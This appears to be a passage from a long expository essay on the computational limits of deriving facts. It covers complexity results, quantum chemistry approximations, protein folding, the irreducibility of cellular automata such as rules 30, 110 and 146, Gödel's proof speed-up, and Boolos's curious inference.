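The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* tends to zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any positive constant *c*. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constant hidden in the *O*, it is exactly 1 at *n* = 65,536, so there is no saving over 2<sup>*n*</sup>. It doesn't fall to one half until *n* reaches 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup> statements.

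The actual algorithm is further from use than this suggests. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the paper's own settings to calculate how large a problem must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every possibility. For the version with the best running time, the problem needs at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> statements or conditions, a number with over 39,000 digits. The algorithm therefore tries every possibility on any problem that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow expects no descendant of it will ever beat the SAT solvers people already use.

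The refutation matters more for what researchers can claim to know. Many results had the form "if the hypothesis is true, this other problem is hard too". One concerned the edit distance between two texts, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one into the other. A stronger version of the hypothesis implied that any method needs a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the texts' length. As Fortnow points out, this may still be true, but it needs another argument now that the premise is known to be false. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of *n* cities, the new algorithm gives no improvement, and the best known method still takes roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps.

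Researchers can sometimes prove that a problem is hard. Deciding who wins a chess position on an *n* × *n* board provably takes exponential time. A newer case is matrix multiplication, a basic operation on tables of numbers. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts how OpenAI first reduced the work from about *n*<sup>2.37</sup> to *n*<sup>2.25</sup> and then, within weeks, proved that arithmetic circuits, a standard model of such calculations, can do no better. The blogger writes that it "never occurred" to them that anyone would prove 2.25 optimal. Such proofs are still rare, and they too describe only how the work grows with *n*, so the chess theorem implies nothing about the ordinary board, where *n* is always 8.

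### Costs that fall without a theoretical breakthrough

In November 2026, Anthropic presented a new quantum attack on some mathematical problems behind the latest encryption standards. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers found that the attack greatly slows the theoretical growth in computing needed as the problems get larger, but that it needs vastly more computing than older attacks against the standards as people use them. They called its scale "galactic", a term for algorithms that beat the alternatives only on problems larger than anyone will ever need to solve.

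Other work that month reduced the computing needed in practice without removing the underlying difficulty. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind's agents and the cryptographers working with them found two ways to attack an outdated size of RSA key with less computing, one of them concerning factoring. Keys of 2,048 bits and above stayed secure. Weis similarly set his record by moving a known method to different hardware. For a reasoner with a fixed budget *C*, a tenfold saving of this sort can matter more than the resolution of a famous conjecture.

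No one has publicly proved that factoring is hard, either. Even the running-time formula for the number field sieve rested on unproven assumptions until Google Research published six AI-generated papers that removed them. In BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), security executive Charles Guillemet explains that these papers establish how long the existing method takes and do not make it faster. The same article reports a rumour that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a polynomial-time method. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the systems, so it neither confirms nor rules out a faster way to factor. According to the statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always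 existed". If so, some derivations have always required less computing than anyone had supposed.

### The laws of chemistry and the price of using them

Similar limits apply to facts about the physical world. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind much of physics and all of chemistry were completely known. The only difficulty, he said, was that applying them exactly leads to equations "much too complicated to be soluble". He recommended developing approximate methods that would explain the main features of complicated atoms and molecules without too much computation.

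The equations are so complicated because electrons repel one another, so a calculation can't treat them one at a time. Quantum mechanics describes them jointly by a *wavefunction*, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons together. Suppose we divide space coarsely, into a grid with 10 points along each side. One electron can be at any of 1,000 points, so describing it takes 1,000 numbers. Two electrons have a million joint arrangements and three have a billion. In general, *N* electrons on a grid with *K* points per side need

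$$K^{3N}$$

numbers. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons and so needs 10<sup>84</sup> numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are interchangeable, which lets a program skip arrangements that differ only in which electron is where, but that still leaves about 10<sup>54</sup>. And this is only the storage. Solving the equation comes afterwards.

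Chemists can still calculate the properties of salt because they use other descriptions. The most popular, *density functional theory*, works with the density of electrons at each point in space, which takes 1,000 numbers on the same grid, however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density is in principle enough for a system in its lowest energy state. But their proof doesn't supply a usable formula for the part of the energy that comes from the way electrons avoid each other, so chemists have to approximate it. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed that an efficient general method for calculating this part exactly would solve a class of problems that most researchers think are hard even for quantum computers. So the computing needed for an exact calculation probably still grows exponentially with the number of electrons, and the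 approximation avoids this by giving up some accuracy.

The accuracy of a derivation depends on the property being derived. The *band gap* of a material is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have, and it determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. A simple approximation called LDA treats the electrons near each point as part of a uniform cloud, and often gives band gaps that are too small by a factor of two or more. A more careful approximation, called GW, better describes how electrons interact. In comparisons that Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues published in 2006, a full version of GW was sometimes almost exactly right, but missed the measured value by around 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide.

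The better method also costs more. The work for LDA typically grows as the cube of the number of electrons, and for GW as the fourth power. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a given machine, and the methods differ only in those powers, the times are as follows:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

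Both methods run in polynomial time, and both become impractical anyway. "Polynomial" is a reasonable first guess at "affordable", but no more than that.

### Could a more capable AI do much better?

In 2023 a computational physicist used the band gap to argue against the idea that a very capable AI could work out whatever physics determines. Suppose someone gives the AI the crystal structure and composition of a material it has never seen and asks for the band gap to within 1 percent. The exact calculation is impossible, and no known approximation guarantees that accuracy for every material, so knowing the laws isn't enough. The physicist argued that even a superhuman AI might not find a good enough approximation, because the best accuracy achievable with a given amount of computing is a mathematical matter, and nothing in the laws of nature guarantees that it will be sufficient. Other properties,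 such as how easily electrons move through the material, may be harder still.

Machine learning had not changed the physicist's mind by then. Its successes in the field mostly made calculations faster, for instance by supplying a good starting guess. A model trained on the output of an approximate method also tends to reproduce that method's errors. The physicist did not rule out better approximations or help from quantum computers, and concluded that the limits were unknown.

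Readers focused on that uncertainty. One asked whether physicists left alone for a century would still be using GW, and suggested that a clever theorist who cared only about diamond could probably devise a better method for it. Another noted that results about hard problems apply to whole classes of problems and their worst cases, and that a particular case may have regularities that make it easy. A third pointed out that a chess player can beat nearly everyone without playing perfectly.

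These replies weaken the argument considerably. "Within 1 percent for every material" is a worst-case demand, and people usually want to know about one material, or to find any material that will do. The physicist described how researchers already run a rough calculation that takes little computing on thousands of candidates, discard perhaps nine in ten, and apply more demanding methods to the rest until only a few are left to make and test. The rough calculation only has to be good enough to rank the candidates. The argument still shows that knowing the laws does not by itself put their consequences within reach, and that we can't tell from an AI's general ability which consequences it would have enough computing to derive. But it gives no reason to think that the approximations of 2023 were close to the best possible.

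### Protein structure

The strongest reply concerned proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, usually hundreds of them, that folds into a particular shape. The sequence of amino acids largely determines the shape, so it seems possible to work out one from the other. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a direct search would be hopeless. If each of 100 links could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> possible shapes.

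Simplified versions of the protein-folding problem are provably hard in the worst case. In one version, the protein is a string of beads on a grid, some of which avoid water, and the task is to find the fold that brings the most water-avoiding beads into contact. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that this problem is NP-complete in three dimensions. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method finds the best fold for every string.

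Yet in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted most of the protein structures in a blind international test. John Jumper and colleagues reported in 2021 that its typical error in the position of the chain's backbone was just under one ångström, about the width of an atom. AlphaFold predicts a structure without searching through all the shapes or simulating the folding. It learned from around 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and it compares a new protein's sequence with those of its evolutionary relatives. If two links touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other, so links that change together across hundreds of related sequences are probably neighbours.

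This doesn't contradict the proof of hardness. The proof covers every possible string of beads, while natural proteins are a tiny selection that evolution favoured partly because they fold reliably. One commenter noted that the method's predictions, which use evolutionary relatives, may be less reliable for artificial sequences that have none. Others doubted that band gaps could be predicted in the same way. Biologists can often treat the atoms in a protein roughly as balls joined by springs, but a band gap depends on the quantum behaviour of electrons. The physicist agreed that it was an open question how far learning could improve band-gap calculations.

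Particle physicists make a similar trade of accuracy for speed. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, report that simulating one collision in a detector takes 1 to 10 seconds and that a thorough analysis may need 1 to 10 billion simulated collisions. That would take a single processor between about 30 and 3,000 years. Models trained on examples from the full simulation can produce similar output 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They can also get subtle correlations wrong, which could lead physicists to announce a false discovery, so their output needs to be checked against the full simulation or real data.

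In these cases most of the work is done before anyone asks the question. Laboratories measured the protein structures and computers ran the slow simulations, and a model trained on the results can answer many new questions with little computing. The time a calculation from first principles would take is therefore a poor guide to what a model can recover. A developer might delete a measured property from the training data because computing it from quantum mechanics would take longer than the age of the universe. If the data still contain the same property for thousands of similar substances, the model may be able to estimate the deleted value in seconds.

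## Are there outcomes that can only be found by running the process?

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating the folding. To study whether every process has a shortcut like this, researchers often use *cellular automata*, which are simple enough to run by hand. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of coloured cells that all update at the same time. A fixed rule sets each cell's new colour from its own colour and those of its neighbours.

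The simplest kind, the *elementary* automata, have a single row and two colours, white (0) and black (1). A cell and its two neighbours can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule gives a new colour for each, so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, possible rules. This is rule 30:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
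| New colour of the cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, read as a binary number, is 30, which gives the rule its name. Starting from one black cell, the first rows are:

```
step 0        1
step 1       111
step 2      11001
step 3     1101111
step 4    110010001
step 5   11011110111
```

At step 1 the middle cell and both its neighbours are black, so the table makes the middle cell white at step 2. It then has a black cell on its left and a white one on its right, which is the pattern 100, so it turns black again at step 3. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.

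### Wolfram's claim

Some rules have obvious shortcuts. Rule 254 turns a cell black if it or either of its neighbors is black, so a single black cell grows into a black stretch that widens by one cell on each side at every step. After a billion steps, a cell is black if it lies within a billion places of the original black cell.

Rule 90 turns a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and produces an intricate pattern of nested triangles. It has a shortcut too. The cell *x* places right of the middle at step *t* is black if *k* = (*t* + *x*)/2 is a whole number and, in binary, *t* has a 1 everywhere that *k* does. Otherwise it is white. For a billion steps, this means comparing about 30 binary digits.

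In a 1985 paper and in his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes have no such shortcut. He called them *computationally irreducible*. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* explains that finding the state of such a system after a million steps requires running it for a million steps or doing an equivalent amount of computing. Wolfram based his claim on numerical experiments. He suggested that most automata with random-looking or complicated patterns are irreducible, and that irreducible processes in nature are why physicists struggle to predict complex systems.

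### How irreducibility differs from chaos and undecidability

A process is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow rapidly, but it can still be easy to predict from an exact starting value. For example, take a number that begins 0.31415926, multiply it by ten, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. After one step the value begins 0.1415926, and after two it begins 0.415926. Someone who knows only the first eight digits after the decimal point knows nothing about the value after eight steps. With all the digits, they could find the value after a million steps by crossing out the first million digits.

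Rule 30 starts from a single black cell, so there is no measurement error, yet nobody knows a shortcut to the middle column. Irreducibility uses up the reasoner's computing budget *C*, whereas chaos makes the outcome depend on details missing from its knowledge *K*.

A type of question is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers every case of it correctly. The question of what colour a cell will be after a billion steps is decidable, because running the rule for that many steps settles it. But questions about whether something will ever happen can be undecidable. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) gives an example for rule 110, another elementary automaton. The question is whether a certain moving pattern, called a glider, will ever appear, given the middle part of the starting row. Running the rule will find the glider if it appears, but if it never does, the run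 goes on for ever without giving an answer.

### What mathematicians have proved

Some outcomes provably can't be found much faster than by running the process. Suppose a predictor could always work out a program's output in much less time than the program takes to run. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and prints the opposite of the predicted output, which would make the predictor wrong. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns developed this kind of argument into a precise theorem in 1965. But the theorem is about programs in general, so applying it to a particular automaton takes more work.

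Rule 110 provides such a link. It turns a white cell black if the cell on its right is black, turns a black cell white if both neighbours are black, and leaves every other cell unchanged. According to Wolfram Science, the online edition of Wolfram's book, he suspected by 1985 that rule 110 was *universal*, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. He later gave the problem to his assistant Matthew Cook, who published a proof in 2004 (Cook, *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*).

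*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes Cook's proof, which uses a very simple kind of computer called a cyclic tag system. Cook showed that one of these systems can imitate any computer, and that rule 110 can imitate that system. A cyclic tag system has a string of 0s and 1s and a list of words arranged in a circle. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the string, adds the current word to the end if that symbol was a 1, and moves on to the next word.

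Universality alone doesn't make an automaton slow to predict. If the automaton takes an enormous number of steps for each computation, a predictor can do the computation directly and skip most of them. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) says people assumed that Cook's construction was this slow, needing exponential time, until Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that polynomial time was enough. So no method that works for every starting row can be as quick as the digit test for rule 90, since it would also predict programs far faster than the 1965 theorem allows.

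Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, showed that predicting *t* steps of the rule is *P-complete*, so it is among the hardest problems in P to speed up by splitting the work among many processors. If many processors could make this prediction dramatically faster, they could do the same for every problem in P. Most researchers doubt that this is possible, but nobody has ruled it out.

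These results still allow smaller shortcuts. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) constructs P-complete automata that take *n*<sup>*k*</sup> steps to imitate *n* steps of another machine, so a predictor can avoid most of the work by running that machine directly. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore overstates the case when it infers from rule 110's universality that computing a cell means simulating every step in sequence, "without shortcuts". Universality also doesn't make every starting row hard to predict. If every cell in rule 110 starts white, they all stay white.

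The question is difficult partly because "no shortcut" is hard to define. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) proposed calling a process irreducible if nobody can compute its *n*th state without following roughly the same path as the simulation. They proved that no method can compute the *n*th state of such a process faster than the simulation does. A later version of the definition specifies that any method must produce, for each earlier step, something from which that step's state can be computed with a little extra work. But according to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), nobody had yet proved that rule 110 meets this definition.

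### The prize questions about rule 30

Mathematicians have proved even less about rule 30. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the middle column: whether it ever settles into a repeating pattern, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether computing the *n*th cell always takes at least about *n* steps. All three were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about the problem.

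On the first question, Condrey (2026) showed in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that the middle column never becomes all white or all black for good. For any choice of colours to the right of the middle cell, exactly one arrangement on the left keeps the middle cell white for ever. Unless the whole row is blank, this arrangement contains infinitely many black cells, whereas a pattern grown from a single black cell always has finitely many. The next simplest case, in which black and white alternate for ever, was still unsolved.

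On the second question, *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives an even split of colours for a starting row chosen by coin tosses, but notes that this implies nothing about the single-cell start.

The third question is the closest to the question of whether rule 30 is irreducible, but even a "yes" would leave a lot of room for shortcuts. Running the rule to step *n* means working out about *n*<sup>2</sup> cells, while a "yes" would mean only that *n* steps of computing are necessary. For the billionth cell, that would still allow a method that needed 10<sup>9</sup> steps instead of 10<sup>18</sup>.

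Some cells of rule 30 do have shortcuts. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) gives a formula for the eighth cell in from the right edge of the pattern, whose colour repeats every 32 steps. A billion is a multiple of 32, so we can tell without computing the rows in between that this cell is white after a billion steps, as it was at step 0.

Nersissian also proves that these periods grow without limit with distance from the edge. The website lists a period of 4,194,304 steps for the 54th cell from the edge. The middle column gets one cell further from the edge at every step, so the formulas for cells near the edge don't help to work it out.

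### Coarser questions

Wolfram's claim is about finding the exact state of a system, but people often want to know something less detailed. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether they could use a simpler automaton to answer less detailed questions about a complicated one.

They first divided the row into blocks of *N* cells. They then chose a *projection*, a rule that turns each block into a single coarse cell, for example black if the whole block is black and white otherwise. Finally they checked whether the coarse row contained enough information to determine its own future. In symbols, the following has to hold for every three neighbouring blocks $x_1, x_2, x_3$:

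$$P\left(f_A^N(x_1,x_2,x_3)\right)=f_B\left(P(x_1),P(x_2),P(x_3)\right)$$

Here $f_A^N$ is what *N* steps of the original rule do to the middle block, *P* is the projection, and $f_B$ is the rule for the coarse cells. If the equation holds, running the original rule and then projecting gives exactly the same answer as projecting first and then running the coarse rule. If it fails, the researchers try another projection or block size.

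One of their examples, rule 146, is small enough to check by hand. The rule makes a cell black if it and its two neighbours are 111, 100 or 001 (where 1 is black), and white otherwise. Its patterns look random. Suppose we only want to know where the blocks of three black cells are.

Three neighbouring black cells must come from five cells in the row above. The first three of those five must be 111, 100 or 001.

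- If they read 001, the next group of three starts 01, which always gives white.
- If they read 100, the next group starts 00 and has to be 001. The group after that starts 01, which again gives white.
- If they read 111, the next group starts 11 and has to be 111, and so does the last.

So three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, five only from seven, and seven only from nine. Nine cells make three blocks, so after three steps a block is all black only if it and both its neighbours were all black before. The blocks therefore behave like cells under rule 128, where a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black.

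Rule 128 is easy to predict because black regions shrink steadily from both ends. If three neighbouring cells of rule 146 are all black after a billion steps, they must have been at the centre of 2,000,000,003 consecutive black cells at the start. So a pattern that starts from a single black cell will never contain three black cells in a row. We can't use this to work out the colour of an individual cell, and changing one starting cell in rule 146 can affect a region that grows without limit.

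Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarser version of 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals, 16 rules in all. They could not tell whether these rules have no coarser version or whether their computers were too slow to find one. There are $2^{2^N}-2$ ways to turn blocks of *N* cells into black or white cells without making them all the same colour, which is 65,534 for blocks of four but about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> for blocks of seven. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) used a better search to cover blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop, but it found no coarser version of the same 16 rules.

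The figure of 240 makes the result look stronger than it is. Rule 110 counts as simplified because it never produces the pattern 01010. If a coarse cell is black only for this pattern, the coarse row turns white after one step and stays white. This is a correct prediction about a universal automaton, but only that it never produces one particular pattern. Song and Grochow explain that every reduction to an all-white row works this way. *Prediction* (2010) overstates the result when it describes rule 110 as "relatively simple and predictable" at the coarser level.

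Even this trick fails for rule 30, because no pattern is missing. Given any pattern, we can construct a row that produces it by working from right to left and choosing each new cell on the left to give the colour we need. The same is true of the other 15 rules, though for some of them we have to work from left to right.

Other examples are more useful. In rule 184, a simple model of traffic, each black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Sorting pairs of cells by the number of cars they hold gives an exact three-colour rule that tracks the traffic jams. Israeli and Goldenfeld also simplified a 14-colour automaton known to be universal, after filling in the parts of its rule that the original design left open. The coarser version has four colours and its cells never change, so some large-scale features of a universal automaton can be read directly from its starting row.

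They suspect that almost every automaton has a coarser version at a large enough scale. The rule for a large block contains no more information than the rule for a single cell, so it has a lot of regularity that can help simplify it. With blocks of two, they simplified about a third of the elementary rules, whereas simplifying random rules with the same number of colours succeeded about once in 16 million attempts. Numerical experiments with larger blocks support their conjecture, but they have not proved it.

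### Weak emergence and Wolfram's wider claims

In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau used irreducibility to define a kind of emergence. He called a large-scale property of a system *weakly emergent* if it can be derived from the rules for the system's parts and the system's starting and outside conditions, but only by simulation. One of his examples comes from the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton in which a certain group of five live cells keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down.

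Broad's archangel could work out any weakly emergent property by running the simulation in its head. Deriving a property that is emergent in Broad's own sense, such as the smell of ammonia, requires a premise that no simulation of the particles would supply.

Bedau meant that no shortcut exists, not just that nobody has found one. Weak emergence therefore doesn't depend on what people know, but this also makes it hard to identify. The triangles of rule 90 would look weakly emergent to anyone who didn't know the digit test. A shortcut also only has to predict the large-scale property itself. We may have to simulate rule 146 to find its individual cells, but not to find out whether it contains three black cells in a row.

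*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) makes a similar point against Wolfram. The molecules of air in a room move chaotically, yet the gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature in one short equation. The book concludes that irreducibility reflects a failure to find the right variables. This is a good objection to the idea that physicists should give up on laws and only run simulations. But it doesn't show that there is a shortcut to the exact outcome, since the gas law doesn't give the position of any particular molecule.

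Wolfram's claims about how common irreducibility is rest on much less evidence. Wolfram Science suggests that even very simple rules can be universal, and that perhaps as many as 27 of the 256 elementary rules will turn out to be. In 2006, Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof of universality only for rule 110 and its equivalents. A complicated appearance is weak evidence, as rule 90 shows. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work suggesting that irreducibility depends on how the problem is represented, and not only on the process.

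### What a faster reasoner gains

If a question about a process has no shortcut, any reasoner, however clever, needs at least roughly as much computing to answer it as to run the process. But a reasoner with more computing can run the process for longer. With a million times more computing, a reasoner directly simulating the cellular automaton rule 30 can run it for a thousand times as many steps, because the number of cells to compute grows with the square of the number of steps.

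A machine that updates a billion cells a second would need about 32 years to run rule 30 for a billion steps. A thousand such machines splitting each row between them could finish in about 12 days, if passing colours between them took no time. Wolfram's team has already computed the first billion cells of the middle column, so for them these colours were derivable in practice, whether or not a shortcut exists.

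Changing the question can reduce the computation needed far more than using a faster machine. Finding the exact state of rule 146 after a billion steps may take an enormous amount of computing, but a person can prove by hand that a single black cell never produces three black cells in a row. So if a developer removes the outcome of an irreducible process from a model's training data, the model may still be able to work out a coarser version, which may be all that a user needs.

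## How does prior knowledge change what can be worked out?

Someone who knows the digit test for rule 90 can find the colour of a distant cell almost at once, while someone who knows only the rule has to run it or discover the test first. So adding to a reasoner's prior knowledge *K* can reduce the work needed to derive a fact that already followed from *K*. The largest known reductions come from mathematical logic.

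### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced a theorem comparing the lengths of proofs in increasingly strong systems of arithmetic. First-order arithmetic, also called Peano arithmetic, allows general statements about whole numbers. Second-order arithmetic also allows general statements about sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic about sets of those sets, and so on. Each system proves everything the weaker ones prove, and some new theorems.

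Gödel's theorem concerns the old ones. Write $\ell_i(\varphi)$ for the number of steps in the shortest proof of a theorem $\varphi$ in the system of order *i*. Then for every computable function *h*, some theorem of the weaker system satisfies

$$\ell_i(\varphi) > h\big(\ell_{i+1}(\varphi)\big)$$

If *h* doubles its input, some theorem's shortest proof is more than twice as long in the weaker system as in the stronger one. If *h*(*n*) is 2<sup>*n*</sup>, or a function that grows far faster, there is still a theorem whose shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than *h*(*n*), where *n* is the length of its shortest proof in the stronger one.

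According to Buss (2021), *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, Gödel never gave a proof of his claim. Other logicians later proved versions that count symbols instead of steps, or that restrict the language of arithmetic. The first publicly known proof of the original claim is in Buss (1994), *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*. Buss also proved the stronger result that there are infinitely many theorems that the stronger system can prove within some fixed number of steps each, while no fixed number is enough for all of them in the weaker system.

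An example shows where the saving comes from. Let *S* be the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros. If *S* had a proof that short, *S* would be false, and a check of the proof could be written out as a proof in Peano arithmetic that *S* is false. Peano arithmetic would then prove both *S* and its negation. Hence if Peano arithmetic is consistent, *S* is true.

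Peano arithmetic can also prove *S*, by checking every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols to confirm that none is a proof of *S*. But since *S* is true, this proof must have at least a googolplex symbols. A reasoner who can also assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent needs only the short argument in the previous paragraph.

### Boolos's curious inference

Gödel's sentence refers to its own proofs, which makes it look like a trick. In "A Curious Inference" (1987) the philosopher George Boolos gave an example without any self-reference. It has five premises, which are easiest to read as statements about whole numbers:

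1. *f*(*n*, 1) = 2
2. *f*(1, *x* + 1) = *f*(1, *x*) + 2
3. *f*(*n* + 1, *x* + 1) = *f*(*n*, *f*(*n* + 1, *x*))
4. The number 1 has the property *D*.
5. If *x* has the property *D*, so does *x* + 1.

The conclusion is that *f*(5, 5) has the property *D*.

The first three premises define a function *f* that grows extremely fast. *f*(1, *x*) is 2*x*, *f*(2, *x*) is 2<sup>*x*</sup>, and *f*(3, *x*) is a tower of *x* twos, each the exponent of the one below. So *f*(3, 4) is 65,536, and *f*(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. *f*(5, 5) is much larger.

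The obvious proof starts from premise 4 and applies premise 5 repeatedly, showing that 2 has the property, then 3, then 4. It takes seven applications to reach *f*(2, 3), which is 8, but more than anyone could ever write down to reach *f*(5, 5). *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) quotes Boolos's proof-theoretic result that every proof of the conclusion in a standard system of first-order logic has at least *f*(4, 4) symbols, so a cleverer proof in that system would also be too long to write down.

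In second-order logic, a proof fits on a page or two. A set is *inductive* if it contains 1 and, for every number it contains, also contains the next one. *N* is the set of everything that belongs to every inductive set. The proof is as follows.

- By premises 4 and 5, the things with property *D* form an inductive set. So everything in *N* has the property *D*.
- Every inductive set contains 1, and therefore 2, 3, 4 and 5. So 5 is in *N*.
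- If *x* is in *N*, so is *f*(1, *x*), because these values start at 2 and go up by 2 each time.
- Suppose that *f*(*n*, *x*) is in *N* whenever *x* is. Then the same holds for *f*(*n* + 1, *x*), because these values also start at 2, and by premise 3 we get each one by applying *f*(*n*, ·) to the one before.
- So the numbers *n* for which this holds form an inductive set too, and 5 is one of them. Therefore *f*(5, 5) is in *N*, and has the property *D*.

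The proof doesn't require calculating *f*(5, 5). It relies on the *comprehension principle*, which says that for any condition we can state, there is a set of all the things that meet it. In first-order logic alone, we can't make statements about all sets. But a first-order reasoner who also has the axioms of set theory can follow the same argument, so the proof is shorter because of the premises about sets.

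### What automated provers needed

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues tried Boolos's problem on five automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs (*Who Finds the Short Proof?*, 2022). These provers use higher-order logic, which includes second-order logic, so they could express the short proof, but they couldn't find it without help.

The researchers then added two definitions, one of "inductive" and one of a shorthand for "*f*(*x*, *y*) belongs to every inductive set". A definition only introduces an abbreviation, so neither added any fact about *f* or *D*. Yet three of the provers now found a short proof within the five-minute time limit, and they discovered the intermediate steps by themselves. E took 13.8 seconds, Zipperposition 85.7 and Leo-III 231.

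The form of the definitions also mattered. When the researchers merged the two definitions into one with the same content, E needed only 0.3 seconds, but the other provers no longer succeeded. A reasoner can in principle ignore unhelpful knowledge, so extra knowledge should hardly ever increase the minimum computation a derivation needs. But a particular search program may still spend its time on irrelevant steps.

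*Automation of Boolos' Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a later experiment with the proof assistant Isabelle. The automatic search ran out of time on the problem alone but succeeded when given one or two definitions. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026), such provers still generally did not introduce the definitions on their own as of October 2026. Their designers build them around methods that avoid inventing intermediate statements, because there are infinitely many possible ones.

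The missing idea is mathematical induction, which students learn in their first year. A language model trained on a few textbooks probably has it already, so a problem that specialised provers couldn't solve may be easy for a model with a broader *K*.

### Lemmas, and the limits of faster search

Boolos's definitions are an extreme case of a common way to shorten proofs. A *lemma* is a statement that someone proves once and then uses in later proofs. In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen showed that anything provable in first-order logic with lemmas is also provable without them, but the proofs get longer. If a proof with lemmas has length *n*, the shortest proof without them can be longer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> or even 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup>, and Pudlak (1998) shows in *The Lengths of Proofs* that no fixed number of repeated exponentials is always enough. Even within a single proof, having to prove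 a line again each time it is needed can make the proof exponentially longer.

Gödel saw that a fast search would not replace this kind of knowledge. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, which Buss reproduces, he asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of *n* symbols. If the time grew only in proportion to *n* or *n*<sup>2</sup>, he wrote, a machine could completely replace the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, "except for the setting up of axioms". Even if P equals NP, finding a proof takes at least as long as writing it down, and nobody could write down a first-order proof of Boolos's conclusion from his premises. A reasoner limited to those premises and first-order logic therefore needs another premise, however fast it can search.

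We don't know how often this happens outside logic. Pudlak notes that logicians can prove lower limits on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems. All known proofs of the four-colour theorem, for example, are very long, but nobody has shown that it has no short proof from the usual axioms. The speed-up results show that lacking an idea can make a proof astronomically longer, but they don't show that missing ideas in chemistry or biology usually have so large an effect.

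### Measuring information for a given reasoner

Proof length applies only to deductions in a fixed formal system. Information theory has measures that work for any data, and some of them take the reasoner into account.

The *conditional Kolmogorov complexity* of *x* given *y* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs *x* and halts when it receives *y* as input:

$$K(x \mid y) = \min\{\,|p| : p \text{ outputs } x \text{ and halts, given } y\,\}$$

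The conditional Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*|*y*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when given *y*, which here is the reasoner's prior knowledge. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on *x*. If *x* is a thousand digits from a lottery machine, a textbook on arithmetic in *y* doesn't help, and the program has to contain all the digits, which takes about 3,300 bits. If *x* is the first thousand digits of π, a few lines of code can generate them. If *y* already contains *x*, the program only has to copy it.

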